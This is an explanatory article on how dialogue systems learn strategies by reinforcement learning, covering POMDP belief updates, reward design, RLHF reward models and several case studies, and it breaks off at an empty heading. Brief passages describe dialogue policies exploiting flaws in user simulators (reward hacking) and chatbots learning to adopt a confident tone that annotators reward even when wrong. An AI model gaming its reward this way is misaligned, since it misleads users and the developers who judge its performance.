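# Learning dialogue strategies from user feedback: how the choice of reward shapes personalisation

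## How a dialogue agent learns from reward

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person by voice or text. Examples include telephone lines that look up bus times, care robots that offer someone a drink, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers first wrote the behaviour of these systems by hand, as a flow chart of questions and replies. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also had systems learn their behaviour from experience through reinforcement learning. The system tries an action, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to choose actions that earned higher rewards.

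The reward can come from a finished booking, a star rating, a smile, or the user sending another message. These measure different things, so systems that learn from them can end up behaving differently. They can also differ in how they personalise, which means fitting their behaviour to one user or to a group of similar users.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

To apply reinforcement learning to a conversation, we have to represent it in a form that a program can calculate with, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a review by Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), credits Levin and Pieraccini with bringing the MDP to dialogue. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) defines an MDP by five parts. The first is a set of states, each of which holds whatever matters for the next move, such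 as what the user has asked for and what the system has confirmed. The second is a set of actions, such as asking, confirming, offering and saying goodbye. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward function gives a number for each step. Finally, a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from earlier in the conversation that still matters.

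A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it knows. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, ten points that arrive two steps from now count as 8.1, whereas if γ is 0, only the next reward counts. This matters in conversation because a question takes the user's time now and helps only later.

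Reward functions for task-oriented systems have often been very simple. In one tourist-information system that Young and colleagues describe, a dialogue earned 20 points if it succeeded and lost one for every turn, regardless of whether the caller enjoyed the conversation. A six-turn dialogue therefore scored 14 if the caller got the right restaurant and −6 if the caller gave up.

### When the agent cannot see what the user wants

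An MDP requires the agent to know the state, but in a real conversation it usually does not. Speech recognisers of the early 2010s still got 15% to 30% of words wrong in cars and public places, and even a perfect transcript leaves the speaker's meaning uncertain. According to Young and colleagues, MDP systems lost momentum because they could not explicitly represent this uncertainty. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) replaced the MDP. Roy, Pineau and Thrun appear to have been the first to use it for spoken dialogue, in 2000.

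A POMDP keeps the parts of the MDP and adds observations, such as the recogniser's output, together with the probability of each observation in each state. Since the true state is hidden, the agent works from a belief state: a list of all the possible states with a probability for each. After every action and observation it revises the list by Bayes' rule. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, write the update as

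$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o' \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\eta(o' \mid b, a)}$$

Here b is the old belief, a the action the agent has just taken, o′ the new observation and b′(s′) the new probability that the state is s′. The sum updates the old belief to allow for the chance that the state has changed. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by η, the total probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

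The belief holds everything from past actions and observations that bears on the next decision, and it stays the same size however long the conversation runs. The policy therefore maps beliefs to actions. The value of a belief, under the best policy, is

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[\, r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid b, a)\, V^*(b') \Big]$$

Under this equation, the agent chooses the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the beliefs that may follow. The equation has no separate term for information, so a question is worth asking only when the answer leads to later actions with higher rewards.

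Recent papers apply the framework beyond telephone systems. *IntentRL* (2026) uses it for a language model that questions a user before a long research task. The hidden state is the user's full intent, which stays fixed for the whole dialogue. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the hidden intent can change from turn to turn. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit belief over candidate items and either asks a question that splits the candidates or commits to the most probable one.

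### Tea or coffee

A small example shows how much an agent's behaviour depends on its reward. A robot has to serve someone tea or coffee. At the start, the person is equally likely to want either, and the robot's speech recogniser reports the right word 80% of the time. The right drink earns 10 points, a wrong drink loses 20, and each further question loses 1. The discount factor γ is 1 and the person does not change their mind, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

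The recogniser reports "tea". Bayes' rule multiplies the 0.5 for tea by 0.8, the chance of this report if the person did say tea, and the 0.5 for coffee by 0.2. That gives 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing both by their total gives a belief of 0.8 in tea. Serving tea straight away is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$$

Suppose the robot asks again instead. With probability 0.68 the recogniser reports "tea" a second time. The belief rises to about 0.94, and serving is then worth about 8.2. With probability 0.32 it reports "coffee", the two reports cancel out, and the belief drops back to 0.5. Serving either drink at that point would be worth −5, so the robot does better to pay another point for another question, which takes it to 0.8 for one drink or the other. If V is the value of asking at a belief of 0.8, then

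$$V = -1 + 0.68 \times 8.24 + 0.32 \times (V - 1)$$

and V comes to about 6.3. Asking beats serving by more than two points.

Now suppose a wrong drink carries no penalty. Serving at once is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Asking again leads to a serving worth 9.4 with probability 0.68, and otherwise to one more question and a serving worth 8. Subtracting the penalty for each question gives 7.6, so the best policy is to pour the tea. Someone watching might call this robot careless and the earlier one considerate, but the recogniser, the user and the robot's belief are the same as before, and only one number in the reward function has changed. The robot double-checks if the penalty for a wrong drink is above 3.75 points and serves at once if it is below.

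The discount factor can have the same effect. With γ at 0, a question is worth only −1, so even the robot that loses 20 points for a wrong drink will serve after hearing "tea" once.

The standard teaching problem for POMDPs works in the same way, with higher stakes. In the version Lauri and colleagues present, an agent must choose between two doors, one hiding a treasure (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (a penalty of 100). The agent can listen first, which carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening the more promising door has an expected reward of −6.5 after one listen and about 6.7 after two listens that agree.

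Language models also have to choose between asking and answering. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) builds a shopping game from existing dialogues in which a user refers to an item, such as "that jacket", when several items might fit. The model can name an item, which scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It can also ask up to three questions about attributes such as the brand, losing 0.1 for each. With two possible jackets, asking is better, because a guess scores 0 on average, while a question that tells them apart followed by the right answer scores 0.9. Yet the earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that language models ask less often than people do and tend to settle on one reading.

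### From calculation to learning

The drinks example can be worked out on paper because every probability is given. A real system doesn't know these probabilities and can have more than ten billion states, so it has to estimate the value of its actions from experience.

In one method that Young and colleagues describe, the program rounds each belief to the nearest of some 750 to 1,000 reference points. For each action at each point, it records how often it took the action and the total reward it received from then until the end of the dialogue. Dividing the total by the count gives an estimate of the action's value at that point. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes one at random because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries.

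This took around 100,000 dialogues, far more than any laboratory could get from volunteers, so researchers trained their systems against user simulators, programs that play the caller. Young and colleagues warn that policy training is extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a simulator, and that a policy can score very highly on the simulator that trained it but do badly with real callers. Researchers now call this reward hacking, meaning that the measured reward goes up in a way the designers did not want.

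### What can adapt to a user

Personalisation can happen in the belief, in the model of the user or in the policy, and it helps to keep these apart.

The robot's belief about what the user wants now changes within a single conversation, even if the robot follows one fixed rule for everybody. For example, a person who asks for tea gets tea. This adaptation is modest, and it can disappear when the conversation ends.

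The user model contains the probabilities used to update the belief. Young and colleagues divide these into the probabilities of recognition errors, of what a user with a given goal will say, and of the goal having changed. All of them can differ from person to person. If the recogniser gets only 60% of a particular speaker's orders right, one report of "tea" moves the belief in tea to 0.6, and serving at once (with a 20-point penalty for a wrong drink) has an expected reward of −2 instead of 4. The starting belief reflects the user's habits. For someone who orders tea nine times out of ten, a single report of "coffee" still leaves the belief in tea at 69%. The calculation is correct, but such a person might feel that the robot was not listening.

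The policy can also differ between users, which Akalin and Loutfi count among the main advantages of reinforcement learning for social robots. Suppose one user dislikes questions so much that each one carries a penalty of 3 points, while the penalty for a wrong drink is still 20. At the same belief of 0.8, serving is worth 4 points and asking is worth about 2.9. The robot should therefore serve this user without asking again, but keep double-checking with everyone else.

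A belief or a model of the user can be right or wrong about a fact, such as whether the person wanted tea, but a policy can be judged only by the reward. If the reward is wrong about what bothers a user, more training will fit the policy more closely to that mistake. A method described by Young and colleagues blurs this distinction slightly by tuning the user model itself to raise the reward. They note that the model's numbers are then no longer probabilities in the usual sense.

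### Where the reward comes from

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose. In Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues' *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, callers pressed 1 at the end of a call if they believed they had found what they were told to look for, and 0 if not. Implicit feedback is a reaction that the designers treat as a judgement although the user did not mean it as one, such as a glance, a smile or a decision to keep chatting.

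Implicit signals require no effort from the user, as Akalin and Loutfi point out, but they change slowly, which delays learning. They also need interpreting. A person may keep talking because they enjoy the conversation or because the system still has not answered their question.

Explicit feedback can be inaccurate, though. Studies surveyed by Akalin and Loutfi found that people who train a robot give more praise than punishment, and give less feedback overall as they grow tired or bored. Young and colleagues remark that many callers will say a system gave them everything they asked for just to be polite, while others who expected the impossible will say that it failed.

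The timing of feedback also affects learning. A rating at the end covers the whole dialogue but does not identify the turn that went wrong, which has to be inferred from many dialogues. Feedback on each turn arrives sooner and is easier to learn from, but it can undervalue turns whose benefit comes later. If the person in the drinks example scored every utterance on its own, "Did you say tea?" might well get a slightly negative score each time. Khebour and Krishnaswamy suggest this as a possible reason why language models ask so few questions, because a label on a single reply cannot reflect what the answer to a question makes possible. Designers sometimes add interim rewards to speed up learning, which is known as reward shaping. Its potential-based form leaves the best policy unchanged.

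Imitating good examples does not avoid the problem of choosing a reward. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also trained a model to imitate an ideal questioner. Imitation treats a needless question and a wrong answer as equally serious errors, so the model makes the same decisions whether asking a question has a large downside or almost none.

The designers may write the reward function themselves, as with the 20 points for success. Or they may collect people's judgements, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. The PARADISE framework was an early version of this in dialogue research. It fitted a regression to predict users' satisfaction ratings from measurable features of a dialogue. According to Young and colleagues, the success rate and the length of the dialogue were usually the best predictors, which is partly why so many systems used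 just those two.

### Reward models for language models

Chatbots built on large language models rely on reward models much more heavily, because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method, RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions, collect human preferences, and train a reward model on them. The language model then generates replies, and the developers score them with the reward model and adjust the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. RLHF is now used alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. In Lambert's account, it mostly shapes style and the preferences that are hard to quantify.

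The preferences usually come as paired comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt x and two replies, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each reply y has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

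If the two replies have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. A reply that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being picked, and one that scores three points higher has about a 95% chance. Training sets the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding five points to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, and a reply can be preferred merely because the alternative was worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, presents the formula as a local approximation and does not claim that human values take the form of a single number.

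When developers train the language model against these scores, they normally subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. They do this because the reward model's score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy optimised too hard for it can get worse by any other standard. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but still depends on what the annotators preferred.

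*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that those preferences are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and that reasonable annotators disagree. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people into one reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the resulting score depends on how developers sampled and combined the answers, and is not a neutral measure of "human preference". Annotators may also favour a confident answer that is wrong. If enough of them do, the reward model can learn to score confidence highly, and the chatbot can then use a confident tone in conversations that no annotator has read.

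## A telephone restaurant guide scored on task success

People call a telephone information line for something specific, such as a train time or a restaurant's phone number, and researchers can often check whether they got it. These lines are therefore a good place to compare rewards. Designers still have to decide how much to reward success relative to the time it takes, and whether to judge success by the check or by the caller's opinion.

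### Satisfaction and completion in the early systems

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) started from a comparison of two programs that gave Italian train times. One asked callers to confirm what it had recognised before moving on. The other included what it had recognised in its next question and left callers to object if it was wrong. The first had a higher success rate, but its dialogues were about twice as long, so nobody could settle which program was better.

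Walker and colleagues proposed to let users' satisfaction ratings decide how much each factor should count. They defined performance as

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i)$$

Here κ (kappa) measures how often the right information got across, corrected for matches that would happen by chance. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the total number of utterances or the number used to repair misunderstandings. N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression on users' ratings. Once the weights are fitted, the formula can estimate ratings without further surveys, and later researchers used it as a reward.

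In the paper's worked example, which uses invented data for 16 users, success has a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78. The program with more successes gets the lower score because its callers spent so long on corrections, although the difference is just short of statistical significance. The example shows that satisfaction ratings could reverse a ranking based on success alone, but it isn't evidence of what callers prefer, because the data are invented.

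Walker and colleagues point out that the formula gives the same credit for any correct answer, so a slow local train counts as much as an express. It also uses the same weights for every user. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that in tests on systems for email, voice dialling and train times, PARADISE could predict ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users. Researchers now use PARADISE mainly as a baseline for newer methods, according to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021).

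NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, kept the satisfaction survey but left it out of the reward, so we can see what happened to callers' opinions when a system learned from task completion alone. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011) describe the experiment in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2002.

NJFun had to find out an activity, a town and a time of day. It learned only when to ask an open question or a narrow one, and when to confirm what it had heard. It made these choices in 42 states with two options in each, so there were 2⁴² possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion. To gather data, the researchers had 54 AT&T employees call a version that picked between the options at random, which produced 311 dialogues. A dialogue earned +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, town and time in the caller's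 assigned task, and −1 otherwise. The researchers used these dialogues to estimate the transition probabilities and compute the best policy. Under that policy, NJFun began with "How may I help you?", switched to narrower questions if it had to ask again, and confirmed mostly when the speech recogniser's confidence was low.

Another 21 employees tested the result. Completion rose from 52% to 64%, just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.059), and a measure that gave partial credit rose significantly. The callers did not seem any happier, though a test with only 21 of them might miss a modest improvement. On a five-point scale, their agreement that it was easy to find the place they wanted went from 3.38 to 3.39, and their willingness to use NJFun regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72. None of the five survey measures changed significantly. Very good and very bad ratings both became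 rarer, which Singh and colleagues could not explain.

The change in average completion also differed between new and practised callers. With the learned policy, completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four of each person's six tasks. It fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though that drop could be due to chance. Most of the training dialogues came from people who had already made two calls, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy therefore suited practised callers better than beginners. A line that most people call only once may need a different policy.

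### Who decides whether a call succeeded

A group at the University of Cambridge built a similar guide to about 150 restaurants in the city. Callers could narrow the choice by food, area and price, then ask for a phone number, address or postcode. The system kept a belief state about what they wanted. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained the guide with a reward of 20 points for a success, minus the number of turns, N (a turn is one exchange between the system and the caller). The tourist-information system described earlier used the same reward.

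The reward depends on what counts as a success. In one of the paper's examples, a paid caller is told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system suggests a restaurant called Cote. The caller asks for the phone number, gets it, says thank you and hangs up. The objective check, which compares the dialogue with the assigned task, counts this as a failure because the system never gave the address, but the caller rates it a success. If we count three turns, the reward is −3 using the objective check and 17 using the caller's rating.

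The system had done everything the caller asked, so a penalty would discourage correct behaviour. This problem was common because, in the group's experience, paid callers departed from their assigned task at least 20% of the time.

Callers' ratings also had problems. Gašić and colleagues trained an earlier version on 2,960 calls, using the callers' ratings of success as the reward. At first the ratings matched the objective measures of success closely, but after about 1,500 dialogues they diverged. When the system still acted at random, callers rated 26% of the incomplete dialogues as successes. With a policy already trained on a simulator, they rated 68% as successes. Some of the callers had forgotten to ask for something, as in the Cote example. Gašić and colleagues also suggest that people spot a failure more easily when the system behaves irrationally than when the conversation makes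 sense. Callers were also less likely to give credit for a completed task if the system had behaved oddly during the call.

These errors matter a great deal for learning. In simulations by the same group, giving the wrong reward 30% of the time did more damage than misunderstanding the caller at random rates of up to 50%.

The group therefore trained only on dialogues where the objective check and the caller agreed. This excluded doubtful cases but wasted many calls. In *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015), it took about 850 calls to collect 500 usable dialogues. The filter also depends on an assigned task, which a member of the public calling to find a restaurant does not have.

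The 2015 paper replaced the check with a neural network that estimated whether a dialogue had succeeded. The network was trained on dialogues with a simulated caller. Simulated callers never forget to ask for the address, so these dialogues failed the objective check only when the system had left something out. After training on 18,000 dialogues, the network classified more than 93% of test dialogues correctly. Paid callers reported success in 89.5% of calls to a system trained with the network's estimates, compared with 84.9% for a system trained with the filter. However, a simulator takes a lot of work to build and only roughly imitates real people.

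### How the system decided when to ask

The 2016 system did not use the simulator. It asked callers whether the call had succeeded, but only when their answer was likely to be informative, and it allowed for some answers being wrong.

The first step turns each dialogue, however long, into a list of 64 numbers called an embedding. The system records 74 features for every turn, covering what the caller most likely meant, the probabilities of the various things the caller might want, what the system did, and how far into the call the turn came. A recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes sequences, goes through the turns forwards and backwards and produces a vector hₜ for each one. The embedding is the average over all T turns:

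$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

A second network reconstructs the original features from d. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction more accurate, so nobody has to label dialogues as good or bad at this stage. The researchers trained the networks on 8,565 earlier calls about Cambridge restaurants, then plotted the embeddings of 650 other calls. Long and short calls ended up in different regions. The long failures mostly lay close together, but other failures were scattered among the successes.

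Next, a Gaussian process classifier estimates the probability that the caller would call the dialogue a success. A Gaussian process makes predictions from similar cases, on the assumption that dialogues with similar embeddings tend to have similar outcomes. The strength of this connection between dialogues d and d′ is

$$k(d,d') = p^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d-d'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

The value p sets how strong the connection is, and l sets how quickly it fades with distance. The classifier also has a noise term, σₙ², which allows for careless or mistaken ratings. If a caller presses the wrong button after a good call, this term reduces how much that rating lowers the estimate for all similar calls.

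For a new dialogue, the classifier produces a score with a mean μ and a variance σ². The variance is high if the system has few ratings for similar dialogues. The probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the score into a probability. If the mean is 2 and the variance is 0.5, the probability is about 0.95. If the variance is 3, the same mean gives only about 0.84.

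If this probability falls between 1 − λ and λ, the system asks the caller for a rating with the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The threshold λ starts at 1, so the system nearly always asks, and falls to 0.85 over the first 50 dialogues. From then on, the system asks whenever the probability is between 0.15 and 0.85. In the example above, it would ask in the second case but not in the first.

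If the caller answers, the answer determines whether the dialogue earns the 20 points, and the classifier adds the answer to its data. If the system does not ask, the classifier's prediction determines the reward. A learning method called GP-SARSA then updates the policy, using another Gaussian process to estimate the total future reward of each action in each belief state. It also uses what it learns in one belief state to estimate rewards in similar ones, so it needs only hundreds of dialogues.

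### What the callers reported

Su and colleagues recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They trained four systems that differed only in how they calculated the reward, with 500 dialogues per system and three runs of each. Between the 400th and 500th dialogues, callers reported success in 91.7% of calls to the new system. The figure was 90.7% for a system that treated every rating as correct, 89.0% for one that used the network trained on simulated callers, and 85.0% for one that used the filter. The differences between the top three were not statistically significant.

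The researchers then continued training two of the systems to 850 dialogues. In this stage, callers reported success in 90.9% of calls to the new system and 87.1% of calls to the system that took ratings at face value. The difference is significant, and Su and colleagues think the noise term explains it.

The saving in ratings was larger, as the new system asked for about 150 in 850 calls, while the face-value system needed one after every call. In the remaining 2,096 calls across the three runs, the system did not ask for a rating, and the classifier's prediction set the reward. The classifier was right about almost all the calls that callers considered successful. But it identified only 52% of the 204 that callers considered failures, so nearly a hundred failed calls earned 20 points each. By this stage successes outnumbered failures by about nine to one, which biased the classifier towards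 predicting success.

The results have two other limitations. The policy and the classifier started untrained, but the embedding had already been trained on more than 8,000 calls about the same restaurants. The success rates were also reported by the callers themselves, who were paid to ask about restaurants where they did not plan to eat. Given what Gašić and colleagues found, some of the callers who reported success probably hung up without the postcode they had been told to get.

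### What a policy learns from success minus turns

A dialogue of N turns that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of 20p − N. An extra turn is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Suppose the call will succeed only if the system has understood the area correctly, and one question would remove any doubt. The system should ask if it is 80% sure of the area, but not if it is 97% sure.

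The same calculation applies to giving up. If ten more turns would give a 40% chance of success, they are worth 8 − 10 = −2 points, so the best policy is to end the call, even though a patient caller might well prefer to continue.

A major advantage of this reward is that the system gains nothing by keeping callers on the line. Someone who wants a phone number probably wants it quickly, so the reward fits the caller's goal fairly well.

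However, the score leaves out most of what the call was like. Su and colleagues print two calls that both callers rated as successes. In one, the caller asks for European food, gets a suggestion, asks for the address and phone number, and says goodbye. In the other, the system has more trouble understanding the caller, who wants somewhere expensive in the south of the city. When the caller asks for an alternative to the first suggestion, the system asks whether they want the south. It then suggests another restaurant, and the caller has to ask for the details in two steps. Counted as three and six exchanges, the calls earn 17 and 14 points. The three-point difference reflects only the extra turns, not any irritation the second caller may have felt.

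The system also gets the same 20 points for any restaurant that fits the request, even though a caller who asks for European food might prefer one place to another. The caller judges whether the task succeeded before tasting the food.

The reward is also the same for every caller. Each turn subtracts one point, whether the caller is in a hurry or wants to hear about a few more places. The belief state adapts to what each caller asks for, but the policy is the same for everyone. Singh and colleagues mention that some users like frequent confirmations, even unnecessary ones, because they feel reassured that the system understands them. Under the Cambridge reward, a confirmation that only reassures the caller loses a point. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their reward "may be too simplistic for many commercial applications".

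### Scoring the quality of the conversation

Other researchers replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a grade for the conversation, called interaction quality, which runs from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied). Experts assign the grades from recorded dialogues because callers' own ratings vary widely. The recordings came from Let's Go, a Pittsburgh bus information line whose callers actually wanted to catch a bus.

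Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, trained a neural network to predict these grades from features such as the speech recogniser's confidence and whether the system had repeated a question. In tests on other Let's Go dialogues, 94% of its predictions were within one grade of the experts' rating. For a final grade q and a dialogue of T turns, the reward was

$$R_{IQ} = 5(q-1) - T$$

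A top grade earns 20 points before the turn penalty, the same as a success in the Cambridge formula, and each step up in grade offsets the penalty for five turns. The network has no information about what the caller wanted, so this reward works without an assigned task. For the same reason, a call can earn ten points for a grade of 3 even if the caller never got the information.

Ultes compared the two rewards in PyDial, a public toolkit for dialogue experiments, using simulated callers looking for restaurants, hotels and laptops. The table gives averages over five such tasks. The first figure in each pair comes from training on task success and the second from training on estimated quality.

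| Rate of misunderstanding | Task success | Estimated quality (1–5) | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% / 98% | 3.31 / 3.48 | 5.8 / 5.5 |
| 15% | 92% / 91% | 3.02 / 3.20 | 7.1 / 6.5 |
| 30% | 83% / 82% | 2.78 / 2.97 | 8.2 / 7.7 |

On average, task success hardly changed, the dialogues became slightly shorter, and estimated quality rose by just under 0.2 of a grade. Most of the differences in length were not significant, and in one task, San Francisco restaurants with 15% misunderstanding, success fell from 90% to 84%. The rise in quality is hard to interpret because the network that supplied the reward also graded the results. A policy trained to raise this network's grades should get better ones, whether or not a human caller would notice any improvement. *Domain-Independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) had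 found the same pattern in simulation with an earlier estimator. According to Ultes, that earlier work also validated the general approach with real users, but nobody had yet tried the new network with them.

*Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021), a later PyDial study, found larger changes. It used the same reward formula but predicted the grade from the words of the dialogue. In a simulated bus enquiry with six constraints, such as origin, destination and time, success rose from 81% to 97% and average length fell from 11 turns to 8.9. With four constraints, success was 99% under both rewards and length barely changed. The study does not report estimated satisfaction for the trained policies, so we cannot tell whether the conversations also became more pleasant.

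One possible reason the quality reward leads to more successes, even though it doesn't measure success directly, is that it carries more information. Under the success reward, two failed calls of the same length always earn the same score, even if one nearly succeeded and the other had no chance from the start. A quality grade can differ between them, so the policy can learn from failed calls before it has had many successes.

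The advantage disappeared when Rojas-Barahona applied the bus-trained network to Cambridge restaurants, where success was only 44%, compared with 99% for the reward based on task success. The network had learned from the wording of conversations about buses, which differed too much from the wording of conversations about food. Ultes's network had also learned from the bus line, but it relied on signs of trouble such as low recogniser confidence and repeated questions. These signs mean much the same whatever the call is about, and its policies succeeded 99% of the time in the same restaurant task when there were no misunderstandings.

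## A robotic wheelchair that learns one user's words and preferences

The Cambridge guide used the same policy for every caller, which is reasonable when many people call. A robotic wheelchair has the same user every day, so its dialogue system can learn what that person calls each place and how many questions they will tolerate. Mistakes also matter more, because a misheard word can take the user to the wrong part of the building.

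*Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management* (Doshi and Roy, 2007) presents a system of this kind developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The hidden state in its POMDP is the place the user wants to go. There are five possible places, and two more states mark the start and end of a dialogue. The system can ask where the user wants to go, ask them to confirm a particular place, drive somewhere or do nothing. It observes only keywords from the speech recogniser, and ignores grammar and word order.

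The designers have to guess how much each action is worth to the user. In one simulation, Doshi and Roy started the system with guesses that differed from the simulated user's real preferences:

| Action | Initial guess | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 100 | 100 |
| Asking where to go | −1 | −10 |
| Confirming the right place | −1 | −1 |
| Confirming the wrong place | −10 | −2 |
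| Driving to the wrong place | −50 | −500 |

Suppose the system is 98% sure of the destination and only the penalty for its next action counts. Under the initial guesses, driving off has an expected penalty of 1 point, slightly less than the 1.2 points for confirming first. For the simulated user, driving off has an expected penalty of 10 points and confirming only about 1. A system that relies on the initial guesses will therefore drive off too soon for this user.

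### Learning words by counting

Doshi and Roy's system keeps probabilities for the user's current goal and for the model's parameters: the words the user says for each place, the recogniser's errors, the places the user tends to visit, and the rewards.

For words, the system uses a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a table of counts. If αᵢ is the count for word i at a given destination, the expected probability of hearing that word is

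$$E[p_i] = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

The designers choose the starting counts. Larger counts express more confidence, since it then takes more evidence to change the probabilities.

For example, suppose the counts for the parking lot are 3 for "parking", 1 for "deck" and 1 for "tower". The expected probability of "deck" is then 1/5, or 20%. Suppose it is also 20% for the only other likely destination, the information desk. If both places were equally likely beforehand, each still has a probability of 50% after the user says "deck".

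The user now says "deck", and the conversation ends with a successful trip to the parking lot. Without any rating from the user, the count for "deck" rises to 2 and its probability to 2/6, or 33%. The next time the system recognises "deck", its belief in the parking lot will be 0.33/(0.33 + 0.20), or about 62%. After five such trips, it will be 75%.

To update the right count, the system has to identify where the user wanted to go. It therefore waits until a dialogue has ended successfully, then infers the most likely destination from the whole conversation.

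The same counts can correct for recognition errors. In a later test, the recogniser transcribed a user's "coffee" as "copy", but the system still learned to suggest the coffee machine. It did not have to distinguish an odd choice of word from an ordinary word that had been misrecognised.

### A number after every action

The system can learn a user's vocabulary by listening, but not how much the user minds a wrong turn. The first version therefore asked users to enter numerical rewards. It used these to update its parameter estimates, then planned as if each parameter had its average value. Doshi and Roy show that this gives the highest expected reward if the system will learn nothing further.

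They tested this version with one user at a time, in sets of 36 dialogues, against a version that kept its initial guesses. The wheelchair did not drive anywhere. In the first test, the average reward per dialogue was 37.2 with learning and −16.9 without it. Much of the gain came from dialogues about the parking lot, where the average rose from −187.7 to 49.1 because the system learned that this user called it "the deck". In a second test, with real speech recognition, the average was 55.9 with learning and 45.0 without it. With only one user in each test, these figures show the method can work but give little idea of how much it would help other people.

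Planning with averages can also keep the system from correcting a wrong guess. If it overestimates how much the user dislikes open questions, for example, it will keep asking the user to confirm particular places and never find out that an open question would have been fine. In a second paper of the same name and year, Doshi and Roy ran a simulation in which a system with poor initial guesses had a median reward of 26.5 after 120 trials, compared with 85 for one with good initial guesses.

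They fixed this by making the user's preferences part of the hidden state. The system kept a probability for each of 48 possible sets of preferences, so it could identify actions that might be worth trying. This version reached a median of 86. When it started with a high probability that the user was harsh, it made fewer serious mistakes early on and eventually performed just as well.

The user still had to give a number after every action, which is tedious. The system also had to make a mistake before it could learn the penalty, so a user who hated being driven to the wrong place had to be taken there first. People also find the numbers difficult. Doshi and Roy, in *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement*, report that they often struggled to explain to users in their laboratory which rewards would lead to the desired behaviour.

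### Asking what it should have done

Doshi and Roy instead used meta-actions, which are questions about how the system should behave. For example, the wheelchair might ask whether it should still confirm a destination when it is 90% certain. Another question was "If I'm clueless, should I list options for you to confirm?"

The system can infer something about the user's rewards from the answers. Suppose a confirmation has a penalty of 1 point and a wrong trip has an unknown penalty L. At 90% certainty, driving off has an expected penalty of 0.1 × L. If we ignore any later questions, L must be above 10 for a user who wants the confirmation and below 10 for one who would rather just go. The system can therefore rule out every set of preferences that does not fit the answer, without anyone having to take a wrong trip.

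Asking about preferences requires less feedback than having the user rate every action, partly because one answer can affect decisions about every destination. The system also asks only when the preferences the user might have would call for different actions. If all the plausible preferences call for a confirmation, it can confirm without asking which ones the user has.

Doshi and Roy tested the idea on simulated users, with penalties of 100 or 500 for a wrong trip and 5 or 10 for confirming the wrong place. For a harsh user, the meta-actions made little difference to the median reward but prevented many of the worst dialogues. For a forgiving user, they helped slightly, because a system without them remained more cautious than necessary.

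### Deciding when to ask

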